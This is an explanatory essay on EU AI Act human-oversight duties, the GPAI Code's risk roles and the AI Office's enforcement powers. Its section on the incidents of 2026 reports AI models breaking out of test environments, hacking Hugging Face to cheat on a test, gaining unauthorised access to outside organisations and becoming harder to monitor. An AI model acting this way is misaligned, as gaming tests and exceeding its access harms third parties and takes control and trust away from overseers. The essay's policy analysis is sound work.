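|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
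| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to the outside | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company that reports an incident must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report must explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do it.

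### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among people at different levels. A large company can meet the main requirement by assigning four roles in this way:

| Role | Task | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Oversee how the company manages risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of research or head of product |
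| Support and monitoring | Help manage risk and check how well this works | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

These people do a very different job from the recruiter who oversees the ranking tool. The recruiter can move an applicant up the list if the tool marks her down for a career break, and the model developer's chief risk officer will never hear of it. But if the model starts hiding its mistakes in hundreds of products, the recruiter will probably see only a few odd results. The chief risk officer is much better placed to find the pattern, and the company's managers can withdraw the model. Their role is closest to what the 2019 guidelines call human-in-command.

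Commitment 8 is stricter than the rules for overseers in two respects. It separates the chief risk officer from the people who develop and sell the model, whereas the recruiter may both use the ranking tool and oversee it, a double role that worries Baum and Laux. It also requires companies to provide appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for managing risk, while Article 26 requires only "necessary support" for an overseer.

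But Commitment 8 does not require any of these four people to watch a model while it acts, or to be able to stop it within seconds. A company could also fill all four roles and then ignore its chief risk officer. To prevent this, the Code requires a "healthy risk culture", indicated for example by staff who feel able to raise concerns and no retaliation against those who inform the authorities. An authority would find these signs harder to check than whether the four roles are filled.

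The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, focuses on the division of responsibilities because that is what most needs clarifying. It includes a detailed checklist for companies, but it appeared only in late October, more than a year after the Code.

### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

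Until August 2026, the Commission depended largely on companies' goodwill. In May of that year, its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for more information about Mythos, one of its powerful models, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and require companies to give it access. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

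The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, which could help if the company might otherwise adjust the model in response to the tests.

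Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the rules, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission plans to add evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that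 the office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model had guessed login details and treated their use as allowed by the test.

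A developer can lose the ability to direct a model reliably and still be able to shut it down. The incidents seem to be of this milder kind, but the Commission treats them as loss of control. It called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss them, whether people can still monitor new models, and whether AI could improve itself.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By early September, it had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of advanced models. It did not name the developers, and it left out some companies it had already been in close contact with (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The requests covered security, testing by outsiders and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among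 other things, the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents about the incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Her statement is close to the principle in Recital 27, but the Commission is enforcing it here through duties on risk and security.

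In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That would affect the whole process in the Code, because a company cannot assess or control behaviour it cannot see.

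Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the two companies' replies.

OpenAI may face a separate problem over an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, but a company could still argue that the Act did not apply to the test.

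### Do the rules apply before a model is released?

The case against the Commission starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The same article excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers argued in October that this exclusion puts the summer's incidents beyond the Act.

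The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this reading, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Companies that sign the Code also recognise that they should manage risk before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

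The Act's wording does not settle how far the duties in Article 55 apply before a model is released. If none applied before release, the word "development" would add little, although it could refer to updates of models already on the market. But if the duties applied in full to every test, the exclusion in Article 2 would have very little effect on these models.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face did reach outside the laboratory, but breaking into another company was almost certainly not the system's intended purpose.

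The Commission's case may depend largely on which model escaped. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as a flagship. If OpenAI was testing a version it already sold in the EU, it could not easily claim the test came before release. The case would be harder for the Commission if the model was purely internal.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", but a model can now harm outsiders before it becomes a product. EU product liability law lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

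Even if the duties apply, some remedies are poorly suited to unreleased models. The Commission cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has, though it may be able to block its release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company could also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Pandit would rather see regulators check whether companies keep their promises in the Code, and clarify which safeguards regulators can demand. One such safeguard might be to cut off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

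The timing of the incidents could also make fines harder to impose. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties under it when their agents escaped. But the Commission only gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, after the incidents, and the companies may argue that it cannot punish them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that their tests were still unsafe after that date.

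## Should the law fix the form of human oversight?

A fixed form of human oversight suits some decisions, such as whether to act on a face match, but not the thousands of small steps an AI agent takes. Flexible wording can cover both, but authorities will find it hard to enforce until someone specifies what it requires. People who value oversight only for catching errors will also want less of it as systems improve, while those who value it for dignity or accountability may not.

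### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between writing a duty as a rule and writing it as a standard. A *rule* specifies exactly what people must do, as when Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match. A *standard* sets a general test that someone must later apply to the facts, such as whether people can "effectively" oversee a system. The technical standards that CEN and CENELEC write are different, and could contain rules in this sense, such as a maximum caseload.

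To protect the 400 job applicants, lawmakers could keep the general test of effective oversight, or they could add a rule that a recruiter must spend at least three minutes on each application. The employer could plan for the 20 hours of work that the rule would require. Under the general test, the employer may not know whether 36 seconds per application was enough until an authority or a court decides. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compares ways of regulating the most advanced AI, calls general tests "principles" and warns that they can lead to arbitrary decisions by regulators.

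But a reviewer needs less than three minutes for an applicant who lacks a compulsory licence, and more for an architect with a large portfolio. The rule also gives the employer little reason to look for a better method, such as hiding test cases among the applications.

A recruiter could evade the rule by leaving each application open for three minutes while she answers email, or by having another AI system read it. The second kind of evasion already happens. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The general test is harder to evade in these ways because neither would count as effective oversight, but it gives the employer more room to argue about what "effective" means.

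The rule would be much cheaper to enforce. An inspector could check the time stamps, whereas proving that oversight was ineffective might take expert evidence about each employer.

### A minimum that better technology cannot remove

Some reasons for human oversight do not depend on how often a system is wrong. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and human autonomy alongside safety and performance. On this view, the law should guarantee a human role no matter how good AI becomes.

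Suppose a housing office's software offers a woman a flat near a violent former partner, and ranks her last when she refuses it. The software may have no way to record her reason, but a person could understand why it matters. She may also want someone to justify the decision and answer for it if it was wrong. Reducing the software's error rate from 5% to 0.5% would not meet either need.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, similarly argues that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgment, because algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. Current language models handle unusual cases much better than the software Green had in mind, which weakens this argument but not the argument for having someone who answers for the decision.

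*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises the concern that automated systems can pressure the people overseeing them to decide without asking who is really making the decision or what will follow from it. A legal minimum might therefore have to protect overseers' time and freedom to question an output, as well as their formal power to change it.

These reasons support a human role somewhere in the process, but they do not show what form it should take. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical clerk who oversees a tool that ranks housing applicants. She may change any applicant's rank, but she has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and the applicants have no way to speak to her. A legal requirement that she confirm every name would do little for the applicants' dignity. A right to reach someone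 who can reopen the case would probably do more, even if nobody had reviewed the first decision.

Human oversight can also make accountability worse. Green describes how police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face match. The three companies that produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to put such a system into use, Green considers them more responsible than the officers.

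A fixed minimum would therefore need to cover the people who choose a system as well as those who use it. It could also mislead the public if the human overseer cannot do the job. Laux cites research showing that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop.

### Lighter duties for useful systems

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo thinks the Digital Omnibus on AI mostly postponed these problems.

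Several of Raposo's complaints apply to human oversight, although Raposo does not discuss it. The technical standards have to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. Some products also need assessments under several laws, and few organisations are qualified to carry out all of them. Sandboxes offer companies little in return for close scrutiny. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause.

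Raposo's best argument is that complicated rules create uncertainty, which favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. A small company might develop a fairer tool for ranking job applicants and then abandon it because it cannot work out what Article 14 requires, while a large competitor keeps selling a worse one. This would harm the applicants as well as the small company.

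*Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* argues more moderately that the Act over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others, but already contains enough tools to correct this. For oversight, the obvious tool is the requirement that measures be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. An authority could accept simple measures for a low-stakes system without any change to the law.

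Critics of the Omnibus think lighter duties are the wrong response. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the amendment "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". This criticism has some merit, because no company has yet had to comply with Article 14, so no practical experience shows that it costs too much.

Many of Raposo's complaints are also about unclear duties, and clearer duties need not be lighter. Raposo praises the new ban on AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it. That fix added a prohibition. A daily limit on how many applications one overseer may handle would follow the same approach, and a small employer could understand it without hiring a lawyer.

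### Proof before use

Green would first ask whether an institution should use the algorithm at all, and whether anyone has shown that people can oversee it. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. None required anyone to test how well people worked with an algorithm before putting it into use. He proposes making agencies justify their plans in two stages.

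In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be off limits, including police face recognition, which Green would ban outright. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide alone.
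- If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work.
- In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that the planned oversight works. Researchers would first test it on laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. After the algorithm goes into use, the agency would keep monitoring it, for instance by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group.

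In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This approach sets a precise duty to produce evidence but leaves the form of oversight open. A benefits office could propose one reviewer, a panel of three or an automatic alarm, as long as it showed that the arrangement worked. Laux, writing about the draft AI Act, thought that reading such a testing requirement into it would go too far. Article 14 of the final Act does not expressly contain one either.

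Laux draws on democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that people can trust democratic governments partly because elections, courts and limits on power are designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Laux calls this *institutionalised distrust* and applies it to human overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* also treats some distrust as socially useful, because it can help keep institutions in check.

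Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Periodical mandates, for example, would force an AI company to change auditors, who may be reluctant to criticise the company if they hope for repeat business. But each new auditor would start with less experience of the system, so Laux suggests some rotation along with a minimum level of competence.

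Laux supports much of Green's proposal but points out that a test needs a benchmark. A hospital can count injuries and deaths, but people disagree about what it means to protect fundamental rights well enough. A confidently worded report could hide that disagreement. Planting errors avoids part of this problem, since a tester can choose cases that almost everyone would call mistakes, but it does little to test oversight of borderline cases.

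Another problem is that both proposals are aimed mainly at public bodies. A ministry could afford a trial with 50 caseworkers, but a firm with one recruiter could not, and it has no city council to review its plans. It would be much cheaper for the software company to run one trial for all its customers, but Green notes that how practitioners respond to an algorithm depends on local details, so a good result for one employer might not hold for another.

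Article 27 of the AI Act already requires public bodies to describe their plans for human oversight in impact assessments. Requiring them to attach evidence would be a fairly small change. It would not fully satisfy Green, who argues that even perfect overseers cannot make an unjust system acceptable and might make it harder for critics to oppose.

### Fewer interventions where the system does better

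Lawmakers could also limit the harm a system causes and let companies work out how much human involvement they need to stay within the limit. For example, a law could set a maximum rate of wrongly refused loans, and a bank whose model stayed below that rate on its own would not need routine human review. This approach has some appeal because an overseer who wrongly overrides an accurate system can add more errors than she removes. Green also warns that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when a trustworthy algorithm handles a task that needs little judgment.

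Aircraft engineers have not settled on one form of human oversight, even though their industry has a strong safety culture. According to Laux, some manufacturers chose "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error. Others chose "soft automation", which leaves the final say to the pilot.

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a version of this idea as an amendment to Article 14. People would not interfere with a system if doing so increased the risks or harmed its performance. The final Act omits this exception and requires that overseers be able to override a system's output in any particular situation, as appropriate and proportionate. A company can therefore argue for fewer interventions, but it would probably struggle to justify a high-risk system that nobody could override.

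However, measured outcomes can mislead because an average doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 applicants, or 2%, while its loan officers used to wrongly refuse 4%. If 150 of those 200 people belong to a group of 500 recent immigrants, the model wrongly refused 30% of that group and only about 0.5% of everyone else. The bank would still meet an overall limit of 3%. Lawmakers could add limits for particular groups, but they could not list every group a model might disadvantage.

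Some outcomes are also hard to observe. An employer rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, and the figures may show no sign of a rare disaster until it happens. Results for an AI agent can go out of date when its developer updates the underlying model. Outcome limits therefore seem best suited to narrow, stable tasks where people soon discover errors. They also don't help a person who wants someone to answer for a decision.

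### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). One was the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, and the other was the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. DG Humana reports that the Commission, on its news page, called a joint statement from the two groups unusual.

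In their abstract, the advisers recommend that the EU avoid compromising existing legislation. They also want regulation to evolve in step with the technology, because they think traditional guard rails are no longer enough. These two aims could conflict if keeping existing law means keeping its exact wording.

The advisers partly reconcile them by proposing that lower-risk applications may progress faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. This is close to the "commensurate" clause in Article 14, which already mentions risk and autonomy. Reversibility is a useful addition. An agent that drafts rejection letters may serve the same purpose as one that sends them, but the employer can correct a draft before it affects anyone. Lawmakers could leave existing duties intact and add stricter ones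 for actions that are hard to undo.

The two aims are harder to reconcile when a new form of oversight would replace an old one. Suppose a bank wants to stop having loan officers confirm every refusal, and instead have an independent team decide 5% of the cases again each week without seeing the model's answer. This could protect applicants better, or it could only save the bank money. The abstract contains no test for whether such a change improves or weakens oversight.

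The advisers recommend giving Europe the ability to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, and to learn from incidents and near misses. This would help to answer the question, because an independent evaluator could compare the bank's two arrangements on the same set of refusals. Someone would still have to decide whose agency matters most, a question DG Humana raises about such statements. Under the new arrangement, the loan officers would lose their say over each case, even if applicants received fairer decisions.

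### Four provisions applied to three systems

The table shows how four parts of Article 14 apply to a police face-recognition system, the tool that ranks 400 job applications, and a recruitment agent that contacts applicants by itself.

| Provision | Face recognition | Ranking tool | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person check | Fits well, because each match is a separate claim that people can check against images. Exceptions exist for police. | Does not apply. A second recruiter who read only the top of the list would miss the same people. | Does not apply. Checking every action twice would take far too long. |
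| Stop function | Easy to provide, but does not undo an arrest. | Easy to provide, but of little use once rejections have gone out. | Badly needed, but stopping halfway through a task can cause harm. |
| Awareness of automation bias | Relevant, because officers start from a suggested match. | Relevant, but a warning does not make anyone read low-ranked applications. | Relevant to the agent's reports on its own work, which an overseer may trust too readily. |
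| "Commensurate" measures | Can require more, such as a minimum image quality. | Leaves time and caseload open. | Allows limits and alerts in place of constant approval, but does not say which actions need a person. |

An authority can easily see whether the police followed a fixed rule such as the two-person check, because the police can record both confirmations. Recital 73 justifies the check by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

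Laux was sceptical of the draft version, arguing that two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgments, and that a third should be added if the aim was accuracy. But either reviewer can block a match without a vote, so the check works mainly as a filter against false matches.

Suppose each reviewer spots 44% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, the same rates as the experts judging AI ratings in the teaching-video experiment. If their mistakes are independent, both reviewers miss a false match 31% of the time (0.56 × 0.56). Together they stop about 69% of false matches but also reject 19% of true ones. The second reviewer helps less if both struggle with the same blurry images.

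Even this check cannot make a very poor system safe. If 96 of every 100 matches were false, as the Detroit police chief's figure implies, these two reviewers would let through about 30 false matches and three true ones. In that case, it would be better to follow Green's advice and not use the system.

The same rule would work badly for the recruitment agent. At 60 actions an hour and two minutes per check, two people would each need two hours to check one hour of its work. The employer would either give up the agent or tell its staff to approve actions without reading them.

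The stop function also depends on someone paying attention. Campos argues in *The illusion of human supervision* that people who supervise a reliable self-driving car gradually disengage and may not react in time when it fails, so they are "set up to fail". Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate EU vehicle rules, but someone who watches a reliable agent all day could lose concentration in the same way. Campos goes too far in reading "effectively overseen" as "constantly supervised". Article 14 does not say that, and limits set in advance may be part of effective oversight.

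Awareness of automation bias is also difficult to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning but not whether the warning made anyone more careful. *State v. Loomis*, a case from the United States, illustrates the problem. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, provided that it came with a list of known concerns and did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

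Green finds this reasoning contradictory. There is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence. If it may, the list of warnings has to protect defendants from the score's errors, and there is little evidence that such warnings work. A court can easily confirm that the list was attached, but it learns almost nothing from this about how the judge used the score.

The "commensurate" clause leaves the most room for argument. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to provide a human in the loop or how to enforce the requirement. This somewhat overstates the problem, since a court could well find that 36 seconds per application is not effective oversight. But an authority has no figure to cite against an employer that allows two minutes. Courts could eventually settle the matter, though the *SCHUFA* case suggests this could take years.

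Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by listing a few actions that always need a human decision, as the Platform Work Directive does for suspending a worker's account. They would not have to prescribe how people supervise everything an agent does. For the recruitment agent, the list might include rejecting an applicant, while scheduling interviews would stay under the general test. An employer would then know which decisions it could not leave to the agent, and an inspector could ask who had made them. The agent could still drop an applicant without a human decision for not confirming an interview in time, unless the law counted that as a rejection.
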